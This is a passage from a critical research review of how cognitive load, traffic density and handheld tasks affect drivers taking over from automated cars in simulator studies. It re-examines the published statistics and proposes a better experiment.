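Compared with having no task, reading delayed steering by about 0.4 seconds and proofreading by almost 0.7. The car also drifted further with either task. Neither task significantly affected braking.

The comparison between proofreading and reading comes closest to isolating mental load, since both tasks kept the driver's eyes on the tablet. Proofreading delayed steering by 0.27 seconds more than reading did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), so it does not establish the abstract's claim that a harder mental task harms steering. By Zeeb and colleagues' own calculation, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The larger gap, between reading and no task, arose partly because readers had to look up from the tablet. They took about a second to look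 at the road, whereas most drivers without a task were already watching it.

The braking result is also less precise than it seems. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, suggests that reading changed braking time by anywhere from 0.04 seconds faster to 0.50 seconds slower. The upper end is longer than the delay reading caused in steering. The Leeds estimate for braking was much more precise.

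Zeeb and colleagues analysed the two events separately, but a significant effect in one and not the other doesn't prove that the effects differ. Subtracting one effect from the other is a fairer test. Proofreading delayed steering by about 0.5 seconds more than it delayed braking, with a rough interval of 0.15 to 0.9 seconds. For plain reading, the extra delay was about 0.2 seconds and could well be zero. So the effects probably did differ between the events, at least for proofreading, the harder task.

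Its cause is less clear. Like Goodridge and colleagues, Zeeb and colleagues think that braking is largely automatic. They point out that drivers responded to the gust faster if they had already been through the other critical event, but braked equally fast whether or not they had been through another event first, which suggests that they didn't need practice at braking.

They also suggest that busy drivers brake to gain time. In the gust event, 32% of the drivers who were proofreading braked as well as steered, compared with 6% of the drivers without a task, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Braking first delays steering, which would produce the same pattern of results even if steering needed no more thought than braking.

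The events differed in other ways too. A car cutting in is an obvious threat, while a gust is invisible and the driver has to notice the drift. Zeeb and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the response type from that of the hazard type. Drivers with no task took 2.83 seconds to brake but 1.98 to steer, so the car that cut in may have taken longer to look dangerous, which could have given drivers who were reading time to catch up.

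Steering against a gust is also a problem for the hypothesis. It seems like it should be automatic, because a push to the right always calls for steering left and drivers make such corrections on every windy day. On a strict reading of the hypothesis, load should not have impaired it. The improvement with repetition suggests that this steering isn't automatic right after a period of automated driving, but nobody had predicted that.

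In a second experiment, *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' state and task performance*, Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021) gave drivers an n-back during automated driving. These drivers also had worse control of the car after the takeover, especially from side to side, and the size of the impairment varied with the load. However, the n-back was on a visual display, so, as with the reading task, it is unclear whether the harm came from looking away from the road or from mental load.

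### Between the first turn of the wheel and the lane line

A driver can begin to turn the wheel before deciding whether the next lane is clear, so takeover time may not include any delay in that decision.

Choi, Sato and colleagues (2020) found signs of such a delay when they loaded drivers with an n-back or the Surrogate Reference Task and then had them steer round a vehicle. According to Goodridge and colleagues, a harder n-back had no consistent effect on response time or on how much the steering varied before or after the car crossed the lane line. But the time between the first steering movement and the crossing grew by about 0.3 seconds with each step up in load.

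At 100 km/h, a car travels about eight metres in 0.3 seconds, so a two-step increase in load would bring the driver nearly 17 metres closer to the obstacle before leaving the lane. Goodridge and colleagues think the delay shows that drivers under load were less ready to begin the manoeuvre, and see it as initial evidence for the cognitive control hypothesis.

It could also mean that they steered more gently. If the car moves sideways with a constant acceleration *a*, the time it needs to cover a distance *d* is

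*t* = √(2*d*/*a*).

Moving 1.8 metres to the line takes 2.0 seconds at 0.9 m/s² and 2.3 seconds at 0.68 m/s², so a driver who accelerates sideways a quarter less would produce the whole effect without hesitating. Mirror glances and the distance left to the obstacle would help distinguish a hesitant driver from a smooth one. This was also the only one of the four measures on which the harder n-back did harm, and Goodridge and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

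Choi and colleagues' results are compatible with a null result from 2019, although the two appear to conflict. Goodridge and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found no effect of load on when drivers started to steer round a vehicle, or on how much the steering varied one second after the lane change. The experiment is probably the one in Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Mental States of Fallback-Ready Drivers in Automated Driving by Electrooculography*, which shares three authors with Choi's paper. Choi and colleagues didn't find a consistent delay in the start of steering either, and their 0.3 seconds falls between the two points that Wu and colleagues measured.

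In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that even a very light task affected steering. They tested 35 younger drivers (average age 28) and 35 older drivers (average age 73) in a desktop simulator. The car was travelling at 25 metres per second when the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck 100 metres ahead. Drivers had four seconds to move into the next lane, where cars were spaced 50 metres apart.

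On one drive, participants did a 0-back task while the car drove itself. They heard a letter every two seconds and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever it was the target letter. The task stopped at the takeover request. After that, the steering wheel angle varied 13% more than when they had no task (p = 0.016).

Remembering a single letter hardly loads working memory, so the effect is more likely to come from listening, responding or switching between tasks. The effect also isn't clearly harmful, because a high standard deviation can come from one decisive turn as well as from repeated corrections. Drivers' average time to collision when they changed lanes was slightly longer after the task, at 1.09 seconds rather than 0.95, although that difference could be due to chance.

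Older drivers' steering varied 30% more than younger drivers', but the task affected both groups about equally. This is weak evidence that age does not change the effect of load. When the same people did a 0-back on a laptop, both groups were about 97% accurate, but on a 2-back, accuracy fell to 75% in the older group and only to 90% in the younger group. A 2-back during the drive would therefore have better tested whether load harms older drivers more.

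### Drivers with more working memory to spare

Peng and colleagues used the laptop n-back for a different purpose from most takeover researchers. Participants took it before driving, and their scores measured how well they could update their working memory. In the Leeds experiment, the n-back was an added mental load, and the experimenters decided when each driver had to do it. Because they controlled the load, their experiment can show how it affects drivers. The laptop test can show only that people with certain scores tend to drive in a certain way, and those people may differ in many other respects.

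The researchers combined the n-back scores with tests of ignoring misleading information and switching between rules. Among drivers who had no task in the car, those with less accurate updating, the skill the n-back measures, steered more variably after a takeover. The correlation was 0.26, or about 7% of the variation between people. After the 0-back, updating no longer significantly predicted steering, but how much performance dropped when switching between rules did (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.29).

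Age may explain much of the link with updating, because Peng and colleagues pooled the two groups. Age group correlates at about 0.37 with steering variability and at about 0.61 with 2-back accuracy, judging by the published tests. If memory and steering were related only through age, they would still correlate at roughly

0.37 × 0.61 = 0.23.

This is only an approximation, because the updating score was based on more than the 2-back, but it comes close to the reported correlation. Analyzing each age group separately would help. The study also included about 20 such correlations, so this one could be due to chance.

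A larger study, *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), avoided the gap between young and old by testing 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. They read a scrolling text for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle. Drivers had eight seconds to respond, but two faster cars were coming up in the left lane, and the first was in the blind spot three seconds after the takeover request.

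Fifty drivers crashed, most of them into the first car. Of the 63 who didn't crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and went behind both cars, and 22 drove between them.

Schnebelen and colleagues had also given the drivers nine tests of attention and thinking. Those who avoided a crash did better on the Corsi task, in which people watch squares light up on a grid and repeat the sequence. An n-back with coloured squares did not distinguish the two groups. These results make sense if the drivers' main difficulty was remembering where a car was after it disappeared from the mirror. When asked afterwards, the drivers who avoided a crash were also better at placing the surrounding vehicles and judging their relative speeds.

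The difference on the Corsi task would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The best model used the Corsi score, hand-eye coordination, annual mileage and two measures of self-control to predict who would crash, with 71% accuracy. Guessing that no one would crash would have been right 56% of the time. The researchers also chose the model from 32,767 possible combinations of scores, which probably inflates its accuracy. Oddly, drivers with better self-control were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers were concentrating so hard on the text that they struggled to switch their attention.

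Every driver in this study read before the takeover, so the results can't show how much harm the reading did. But they suggest that a spoken n-back may be a poor way to test how cognitive load affects lane changes. Remembering the digits takes up memory for words and numbers, while a driver changing lanes needs spatial memory. Under multiple resource theory, a mental task such as picturing a route or the layout of a room might interfere more.

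### Supported, or only consistent?

For takeovers, the results are consistent with the cognitive control hypothesis but don't yet support it over other explanations. The hypothesis predicts that the same load will harm one kind of response and spare another. The Leeds experiment tested only braking, while Choi, Wu and Peng and their colleagues tested only lane changes. Comparing these studies means comparing different drivers, simulators, tasks and time budgets. Zeeb and colleagues tested both braking and steering, but with different hazards, a visual task and no lane change.

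The preprint on urban hazards also fits this pattern, since cognitive load did the most harm when the hazard was hard to notice. But that difference came from the hazard rather than the manoeuvre.

The hypothesis also becomes untestable if researchers call a response automatic whenever load doesn't impair it and controlled whenever load does. To avoid this, they need to classify each manoeuvre beforehand, for example by checking whether drivers with no extra task still improve at it with repetition.

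A better experiment would test the same people on both braking and lane changes, with and without load. They would supervise a hands-off car while doing either a spoken 2-back or, as a control, a spoken 0-back. At the takeover request, the car ahead would move aside to reveal a stationary vehicle, always at the same distance and with the same time budget. Barriers would block the lanes on both sides in the braking version, while the next lane would be open and empty in the lane-change version.

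The time budget must be long enough for drivers to stop in the braking version, so drivers in the lane-change version could also stop instead of changing lanes. They would have to be told to pass whenever a lane is open, and some would still brake. Zeeb and colleagues excluded ten drivers who changed lanes in the braking event. Du and colleagues object that drivers in critical situations commonly brake and change lanes at the same time. It would be safer to keep all drivers in the analysis, including those who crash, and to group them by the event they faced rather than by what they did.

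Because the delay that Choi and colleagues found came after the first steering movement, the experiment should also time how long the driver takes to get out of danger. That would be the moment when the car has left the blocked lane or is braking hard enough to stop short of the obstacle. The result that matters is then

extra harm = (lane change with 2-back − lane change with 0-back) − (braking with 2-back − braking with 0-back).

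The hypothesis predicts that the extra harm will be clearly positive and the braking difference close to zero. The second condition matters because the extra harm would also be positive if load slowed every response by 10%. Load would then add 0.12 seconds to a 1.2-second response and 0.3 seconds to a 3-second one, making the extra harm 0.18 seconds.

Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose each driver's takeover times vary around that driver's own average with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. If each driver did one takeover in each of the four conditions, about 56 drivers would give an 80% chance of detecting an extra delay of 0.3 seconds. The experiment would need more drivers if load affects some of them much more than others.

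A third version could have a car approaching from behind in the open lane. When the lane is empty, the driver mainly has to carry out the manoeuvre, but here they would also have to judge whether the gap is big enough. If load did harm only in this version, that would suggest it affects the decision rather than the steering.

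## How does traffic density interact with cognitive load?

Traffic makes takeovers slower and riskier when it fills the lanes a driver might escape into. It is much less certain whether cognitive load makes this worse, because few experiments have varied both. The clearest combined effect so far is on how soon drivers look at the road, but in the experiment that found this effect, it didn't change how soon they took over.

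Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose dense traffic alone delays a takeover by 0.5 seconds and a 2-back task alone delays it by 0.2 seconds. A driver facing both would be delayed by 0.7 seconds if the effects add up, whereas a delay of 1.2 seconds would mean that the two interact.

Cognitive load should impair takeovers more in traffic than on an empty road. On an empty road, a driver who finds the lane blocked can move over without much thought. In traffic, the driver has to find the vehicles nearby, remember where they are while looking elsewhere, and judge whether a gap is big enough. All of this needs working memory, which the driver is also using to remember digits for an n-back task.

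### How traffic changes the way out

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road. If the vehicles in a lane are evenly spaced, then

spacing in metres = 1,000 / vehicles per kilometre.

At 120 km/h, vehicles at a density of 10 per kilometre are 100 metres, or three seconds, apart. At 20 per kilometre the gap is 50 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and at 30 it is 33 metres, or one second. A denser neighbouring lane therefore gives the driver more to keep track of and less room to move into.

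A driver who brakes to gain time to think may lose the gap in the next lane, whatever they were doing before the takeover request. For example, a driver might be level with the middle of a 50-metre gap and moving at the same speed as the traffic beside it. Braking at 4 m/s² for three seconds would drop the car back 18 metres relative to that traffic. The vehicle at the back of the gap, which started 25 metres behind, would then be almost alongside and going 12 metres per second faster.

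Slower takeovers in dense traffic could occur because drivers have more to take in or because they have less room to maneuver. Du and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not separated these two factors.

### With both lanes blocked

Radlmayr and colleagues divided 48 BMW employees into three groups of 16. Two groups rode in the automated car, one doing a 2-back and the other the Surrogate Reference Task, the visual search on a screen. The third group drove manually throughout while doing the 2-back. Everyone also did the vibrating version of the Detection Response Task. The tasks stopped automatically when the takeover request sounded, and the manual drivers heard the same tone as a warning.

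Each driver encountered the two crashed cars four times, always with a time budget of seven seconds. In two of these situations the crashed cars were in the middle lane, once with other vehicles blocking the lanes on both sides and once on an otherwise empty road. The difference between these two situations is the best measure of the effect of traffic.

| Group | Takeover time, lanes blocked | Takeover time, empty road | Difference | Collisions with lanes blocked |
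|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, 2-back | 2.32 s | 1.87 s | 0.45 s | 4 |
| Automated, 2-back | 2.92 s | 2.41 s | 0.51 s | 3 |
| Automated, visual search | 2.71 s | 2.21 s | 0.50 s | 8 |

Traffic was associated with a delay of about half a second in every group, so its effect did not appear to depend on what the drivers had been doing, although the paper reports no test of the interaction. Some of the delay may be due to inexperience. All the drivers followed the same track, and if they met the blocked lanes early on, they had had less practice by then.

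We can't tell from this experiment what cognitive load did, because every group was under load. The manual drivers were also doing the 2-back, so the 0.6-second difference between them and the automated 2-back group when the lanes were blocked measures the effect of driving versus being driven. Measuring the effect of the 2-back would have required a group that rode in the automated car with no other task.

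The collision results are also less conclusive than they seem. Half the drivers in the visual search group crashed when the lanes were blocked, compared with seven of the 32 others, and the paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.04). But a standard two-sided Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.10 for these counts. The visual task may well have been more dangerous, but with only 16 drivers per group, we can't be confident that it was. The 2-back group had one fewer collision than the manual group, which is almost no evidence of an effect in either direction.

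Drivers' hardest braking averaged 8 to 9.5 m/s² when the lanes were blocked, compared with 3 to 4 m/s² when the middle-lane wreck was on an empty road. Dense traffic and blocked lanes always occurred together, so the half-second delay can't be attributed to either one alone.

### With a gap to move into

A later experiment at the Technical University of Munich, published in 2016, left drivers room to change lanes. Its 72 participants rode in a simulated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Each had three takeovers, with 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lanes. A broken-down vehicle appeared ahead when the takeover request sounded, and drivers again had a time budget of seven seconds. Just before the request, the simulator matched the surrounding traffic to the car's speed and placed the car beside the middle of a gap.

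Half the participants spent the automated drive playing Twenty Questions with the experimenter over a hands-free link, trying to guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The other half had no task. The game simulated a phone call. Like the n-back task, it loads working memory, because players have to remember what they have already ruled out.

Drivers took 2.57 seconds on average to take over on the empty road, 3.42 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 3.51 seconds with 20. Minimum time to collision fell from 2.77 seconds on the empty road to 1.72 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 1.59 seconds with 20. Drivers also braked and swerved harder in traffic and crashed significantly more often, in more than a tenth of takeovers.

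Traffic didn't change how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel. The process model of Zeeb and colleagues predicts this, because drivers need to know what is in the next lane to choose an action but not to get into position.

Most of the harm occurred as density rose from 0 to 10 vehicles per kilometre, and none of the measures changed significantly between 10 and 20. This may be because drivers have to check the next lane whenever it might contain a vehicle, and the check takes about as long whether the nearest one is 25 or 50 metres away. At even higher densities, the gaps become too small to enter, and the driver has to brake instead.

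The delay was longer than the half-second delay in the experiment with blocked lanes. Judging a gap may take longer than seeing that there isn't one. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different people and tasks.

#### What Twenty Questions changed

Playing Twenty Questions narrowed drivers' gaze, as the 2-back did at Leeds. Horizontal gaze dispersion was more than 50% wider among drivers with no task. The players didn't take over significantly later than drivers with no task (p = 0.40), and traffic delayed takeovers about equally in both groups (p = 0.98 for the interaction), even though the players' narrower gaze should have left them knowing less about the traffic beside them.

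The second result is weaker evidence against an interaction than it looks, because it is imprecise. Each person had only one takeover at each density, and the comparison was between different people. A rough calculation from the published tests gives a margin of error of about 0.7 seconds, so the game could have nearly doubled the delay caused by traffic, or removed most of it, without the experiment detecting the difference.

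The researchers had also told all participants that they didn't need to monitor the automation. Drivers with no task may have looked around more without keeping track of the other vehicles. If so, they too had to work out the traffic situation from scratch when the tone sounded.

One hint of harm was that minimum time to collision was shorter among the players (p = 0.04), but the overall test across the four main measures showed no effect of the game, so the researchers didn't treat this as a finding.

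The other hint came from a 79-year-old player who missed a takeover request. The tone sounded while the experimenter was answering a question, and the experimenter had to warn the driver after five seconds without a response. The researchers couldn't rule out poor hearing, and one case isn't enough to show that the game caused the miss. They left this driver out of the analysis of takeover performance, so the averages don't include the most serious failure in the experiment.

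#### Older drivers in traffic

Half the participants were young (average age 23) and half were older (average age 67). In a companion paper's analysis, the difference between the two groups across the measures combined fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Age didn't significantly change the effect of traffic (p = 0.12) or of Twenty Questions (p = 0.74).

This is weak evidence that older drivers cope equally well. Splitting the sample by age and task leaves only 18 people in each group, so any estimate of their combined effect must be imprecise. The driver who missed the takeover request was also in the older group.

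### Traffic on the other side of the road

Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of traffic density from that of available escape routes by putting traffic only in the oncoming lanes, at either 0 or 15 vehicles per kilometre. The driver's own side of the road never had other traffic, so a driver whose lane was blocked could move into the next one.

The 80 students each had eight takeovers at urban and rural speeds of about 35 mph. In four, they had to get past an obstacle, such as a cyclist, roadworks or a swerving vehicle, and in the other four they had to stay in their lane, for example round a bend where the sensors had failed. The eight takeovers covered every combination of 1-back or 2-back, oncoming traffic or none, and a time budget of four or seven seconds.

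Oncoming traffic did not slow the takeovers, which took 2.21 seconds on average with traffic and 2.34 without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.30 seconds faster with traffic to 0.04 seconds slower. Oncoming traffic didn't make drivers brake or swerve harder either. By contrast, traffic in the neighbouring lanes had delayed the Munich drivers by more than 0.8 seconds.

This is the best evidence that a busy road alone does not delay takeovers. Du and colleagues also attribute the harm in earlier studies to the lack of escape routes. But their drivers always had an escape route, so that conclusion depends on comparing their experiment with others that used faster roads, different tasks and a different threshold for takeover time.

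Oncoming traffic also places different demands on drivers than traffic in the next lane. The vehicles beside the Munich drivers kept pace with them, and any of them could be in the way. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, if the oncoming vehicles were also doing 35 mph, one would have passed about every two seconds. A driver can safely ignore them as long as everyone stays on their own side. Fifteen oncoming vehicles per kilometre may therefore require less thought than ten in the next lane.

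The one harmful effect of oncoming traffic was that drivers came closer to a collision in events that required a lane change (p = 0.02). With a seven-second time budget, minimum time to collision averaged 3.27 seconds without traffic and 2.70 with it. With a four-second budget, it fell less, from 1.43 to 1.26 seconds, because it was already so short.

Du and colleagues suggest that drivers took longer to decide. If so, the hesitation came after their first steering or pedal input, since takeover time didn't increase. That would resemble the delay Choi and colleagues found between drivers first turning the wheel and reaching the lane line. As in that experiment, drivers may simply have moved over more gently, in this case because vehicles were coming towards them.

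### A later look, but not a later takeover

Du and colleagues did find an interaction between cognitive load and traffic density in eyes-on-road time, which is how long drivers took to look at the road after the takeover request. The table shows these times.

| Time budget | Oncoming traffic | After 1-back | After 2-back | Extra delay with 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | None | 1.05 s | 1.17 s | 0.12 s |
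| 4 s | Heavy | 0.84 s | 1.33 s | 0.49 s |
| 7 s | None | 1.16 s | 1.23 s | 0.07 s |
| 7 s | Heavy | 1.00 s | 1.30 s | 0.30 s |

With a four-second budget, the 2-back delayed the first look by 0.12 seconds when there was no traffic and by 0.49 when there was. The size of the interaction is the difference between these delays:

0.49 − 0.12 = 0.37 seconds.

With a seven-second budget, the difference is 0.30 − 0.07, or 0.23 seconds. The interaction was significant when both time budgets were tested together (p = 0.01). Load clearly delayed drivers' first look in heavy traffic but did not significantly delay it without traffic.

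After the 1-back, drivers looked up 0.16 to 0.21 seconds sooner in traffic than without it. After the 2-back, they looked up 0.07 to 0.16 seconds later. More than half of the interaction between traffic and task therefore comes from drivers getting faster after the easier 1-back, with the slowdown after the 2-back accounting for the rest.

The researchers suggest that the 1-back left drivers enough capacity to monitor a busy road, while the 2-back did not. If so, some drivers doing the 1-back were probably already looking at the road when the takeover request came. This could lower the average time to look up even if nobody moved their eyes faster. Suppose drivers looking at the tablet take 1.2 seconds to look up, and drivers already looking at the road take no time. The average would be 1.05 seconds if about one driver in eight were already looking at the road, and 0.84 seconds if three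 in ten were.

The group's other 2020 study fits this explanation, since its drivers also looked at the road less during the 2-back. But a spoken n-back has no screen for traffic to draw drivers' eyes away from. Load might still stop them from checking the mirrors when traffic gets heavier, but that is a different effect that would need its own measurement.

#### Why the delay disappeared

In heavy traffic with a four-second time budget, drivers looked up about half a second later after the 2-back than after the 1-back, but took over at almost the same time, averaging 2.23 and 2.20 seconds respectively. Subtracting the average time to the first look from these takeover times leaves 0.90 seconds between looking and acting after the 2-back, compared with 1.36 seconds after the 1-back.

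Under the process model, a late look may not delay the first input if the driver takes even longer to get into position. The 1% pedal threshold may also have been too low, since a driver could pass it by resting a foot on the pedal before deciding what to do.

A more worrying possibility is that drivers under higher load looked at the road for less time before acting. This should have made their manoeuvres worse, but load had no significant effect on minimum time to collision, acceleration, jerk or lane keeping, with or without traffic. In these scenes, with nothing else on the driver's side of the road, 0.9 seconds may have been enough, but it might not be enough to find a motorcycle in the next lane.

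Across all conditions, takeovers took an average of 0.06 seconds longer after the 2-back than after the 1-back, with a rough interval from 0.12 seconds shorter to 0.24 seconds longer. This rules out a large effect of one extra step of memory load on average takeover time.

#### The abstract and the results

The abstract of the paper makes the findings sound broader. According to it, drivers "had lower takeover readiness and worse performance" under high load, short time budgets and heavy oncoming traffic. The results support parts of that:

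| Condition | How ready drivers felt | What got significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back rather than 1-back | Less ready | Eyes-on-road time |
| 4 rather than 7 seconds | Less ready | Acceleration, jerk, minimum time to collision |
| Heavy oncoming traffic | No significant change | Minimum time to collision |

Drivers felt slightly more ready in heavy traffic, with an average rating of 73.5 out of 100 compared with 72.3 without traffic. The abstract states that drivers with low load "responded more quickly" in heavy traffic. Their eyes responded faster, but they did not take over faster. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily cite the paper wrongly as showing that load and traffic together slow takeovers.

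The drivers' ratings do show that they noticed the load. With no traffic and seven seconds to respond, they rated their readiness at 79.9 after the 1-back and 69.0 after the 2-back. But these ratings were only weakly related to performance. Their strongest correlation was with minimum time to collision, at 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

### Three levels of each

The Delft experiment varied both factors more fully, combining a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task with traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. After each takeover, drivers rated from 1 to 5 how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt of handling it.

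Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024) report in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time* that more traffic and a harder n-back both made the takeover feel more demanding and made drivers feel less capable. The level of the n-back affected how capable drivers felt mainly at 20 vehicles per kilometre, and made only a modest difference in lighter traffic.

Liang and colleagues explain this through spare capacity, the difference between what drivers feel able to do and what the situation demands. On a quiet road, the n-back uses some of the capacity drivers don't need. In dense traffic they have little to spare, so the same n-back has a larger effect. The theory predicts this interaction, and the Delft ratings are the most direct sign of it with an n-back.

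However, the paper describes the pattern without testing the interaction. The reported tests have 494 degrees of freedom for 497 takeovers, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated takeovers by 57 people as independent. The rating scale alone could also produce the pattern, because if drivers already rate themselves near 5 when the road is quiet, an easier n-back can't raise the rating much.

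#### From feeling stretched to acting late

A second paper from the project connects these ratings to takeover time. In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and colleagues sorted the takeovers by perceived spare capacity and fitted a line to the averages:

takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity.

Spare capacity is scored from −4 to 4. A driver who feels fairly comfortable (a score of 2) should need about 2.4 seconds to take over, and one who feels overstretched (a score of −2) about 3.7 seconds.

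Traffic density affected spare capacity much more than the n-back did. The researchers trained a model to predict spare capacity from traffic density, the n-back and 13 driver characteristics. Out of a total importance of 100, traffic density scored 37.3 and the n-back 6.6. Being an anxious driver (18.8) and trusting the automation (14.8) also scored higher than the n-back.

In that model, the 0-back raised spare capacity by about 0.2 points and the 2-back lowered it by about 0.2. Multiplying the 0.4-point difference by 0.33 gives a delay of about 0.13 seconds. This estimate is rough because it assumes that load affects takeover time entirely through spare capacity. The delay is small, like the difference between the 1-back and 2-back in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

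The line fits the averages very well but individual takeovers much less well. Spare capacity explained only 13% of the variation in takeover time, and the predictions were typically off by 1.2 seconds. Even this relationship may be partly circular, because drivers gave the ratings after the takeover, and one of the statements about their capability was that they had responded promptly. Drivers who knew they had been slow would score lower on spare capacity for that reason alone.

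### Signs of an interaction in brain recordings

Guo and colleagues combined driving measures with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, they compared simple perception tasks with complex decision tasks at different traffic densities. Task type and traffic density did not always affect takeovers on their own, but their combination did. Drivers took over fastest after a perception task in dense traffic. Decision tasks delayed takeovers and brought drivers closer to a collision.

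This resembles the eye movements in the experiment by Du and colleagues, where drivers with the easier task also responded fastest in heavy traffic, although Guo and colleagues apparently found the effect in the takeover itself. If both results hold, a busy road can help drivers who have some mental capacity left, perhaps because it makes them pay attention.

The EEG results are harder to interpret. Decision tasks lowered the power of alpha and theta brain waves, which the summary treats as a sign of higher load. The drop in alpha power fits that interpretation, but theta power over the front of the head usually rises as working memory load increases. The decision and perception tasks may have differed in ways other than load, such as how much looking they required or how interesting drivers found them.

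Drivers accelerated more smoothly after the decision tasks, which the Omnicuris summary describes as an improvement. But they also started later and came closer to a collision, so the smoother acceleration may only mean that they did less to avoid one. The summary gives no sample size, effect sizes or margins of error, so we can't tell whether this interaction is strong enough to outweigh the null result from Munich.

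### City streets are not just denser motorways

In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared takeovers on simulated urban roads and highways. The 18 drivers took over from a Level 3 car after listening to music, watching a video, or reading news and summarising it aloud.

Drivers responded more slowly on urban roads. The average difference was 0.68 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two settings, which is fairly large. But only 12 drivers had valid data for this comparison, and the p-value was about 0.04. The researchers also timed responses from video recordings, which is less precise than using the simulator's data.

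According to the abstract, delays were longest after the news task. This was true on the highway, but on urban roads the average delay was longest after the video. Overall, the two tasks differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The paper's stated aim is to examine the combined effect of road and task, but it reports no test of whether a demanding task did more harm on urban roads than on the highway. A handful of drivers could explain why the tasks ranked differently on the two roads.

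Even a larger version of this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of traffic density, because urban roads also differ from highways in having junctions, signals, pedestrians and slower traffic. In interviews, the drivers described urban roads as more complex, but they associated highways with higher speeds and more serious consequences. Drivers may therefore respond later in town partly because there is more to understand and partly because waiting seems less risky.

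## How does an n-back task compare with conversation, reading and handheld devices?

A spoken n-back task occupies a driver's memory but leaves the eyes and hands free, whereas texting on a phone occupies all three. N-back results therefore apply best to hands-free conversation and worst to anything the driver has to hold. Even hands-free conversation is only roughly comparable, because an ordinary phone call probably loads memory less than a 2-back does.

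### One task, heard, read or held

The clearest comparison comes from a simulator experiment that kept the task's content the same but changed how drivers received it and answered. The journal paper *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance* (Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt) reports the experiment, and Wandtner's doctoral thesis, *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (2018), describes it in full. Thirty drivers had to repeat sentences of five or six words. In one version, they heard each sentence and said it back. In the others, they read it from a mounted tablet and said it aloud, typed it on the mounted tablet, or typed it on a handheld tablet.

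Each driver had five takeovers, one after each version and one with no task. The car was heading into a bend at 120 km/h when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed broken-down cars six seconds away. A convoy filled the left lane, so drivers had to brake hard within four seconds of the takeover request.

| Task before the request | Crashes in 30 takeovers | Braked before touching the wheel | Gave up the task for good (of 15) | Rated workload (1 to 15) |
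|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Heard and spoken | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Read and spoken | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Typed, tablet mounted | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Typed, tablet in hand | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7.1 |

The fourth column covers only half the drivers, because for the other half the task switched off at the request.

Drivers took significantly longer to get their hands to the wheel when holding the tablet than in any other condition. Typing itself seems to have mattered little, since drivers reached the wheel about as soon after typing on the mounted tablet as after reading aloud from it, although they rated typing almost twice as demanding. Having a tablet to put down slowed the drivers who held it. Five placed it on the passenger seat, twelve dropped it in their laps, and thirteen kept hold of it and took over with the other hand.

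The effect on braking was smaller. Drivers braked 0.45 seconds later on average with the tablet in hand than after the spoken version, and no two conditions differed significantly after Wandtner and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The delay was longer among the slowest drivers. The time by which nine in ten drivers had braked was 1.3 seconds later with the tablet in hand, or 43 metres at that speed. In two later experiments in the thesis, the average gaps were 0.20 and 0.38 seconds, and the gaps at the nine-in-ten mark were 0.52 and 1.81 seconds.

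The crash counts are at best weak evidence that the task mattered (p = 0.10), and experience with takeovers made a bigger difference. Eleven of the 30 drivers crashed in their first takeover, but only nine of the 120 later takeovers ended in a crash. No driver who avoided a crash in the first takeover crashed in a later one.

After the spoken version, drivers took over about as well as they did with no task. This suggests that listening and speaking do little to impair takeovers by themselves, which helps in interpreting the Leeds experiment, since it had no 0-back condition. The result doesn't show that mental load is harmless, because repeating a sentence is much closer to a 0-back than to a 2-back, and the drivers rated it as very light work.

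Ten of the 15 drivers who could continue the spoken task kept repeating sentences throughout the takeover, while none continued the task with the tablet in hand. People seem to drop a task when they can see that it gets in the way, so a driver on a hands-free call may well keep talking.

### Hands, eyes and memory as separate bottlenecks

These results make sense if the hands, the eyes and working memory can each delay a takeover. In the process model of Zeeb and colleagues, holding something delays a driver's physical readiness, while looking at the road late or having a loaded working memory delays mental readiness.

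A strict version of that model would predict that holding a tablet delays steering but not braking, because the foot is free. Nine drivers did brake before they touched the wheel, but on average braking was later too. Wandtner suggests this is because the drivers had been looking at the tablet, and because deciding where to put it takes some of the same thought as deciding how to avoid the broken-down cars. A handheld task can therefore interfere with seeing, deciding and using the hands at the same time.

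Wandtner then tried to isolate the effect of memory by making the handheld task mentally harder without changing what the eyes and hands did. Fourteen other drivers either copied sentences on a handheld tablet or typed them with the letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that "drive" became "deirv". They rated the mental demand of copying at 6.2 out of 15 and that of alphabetizing at 11.1.

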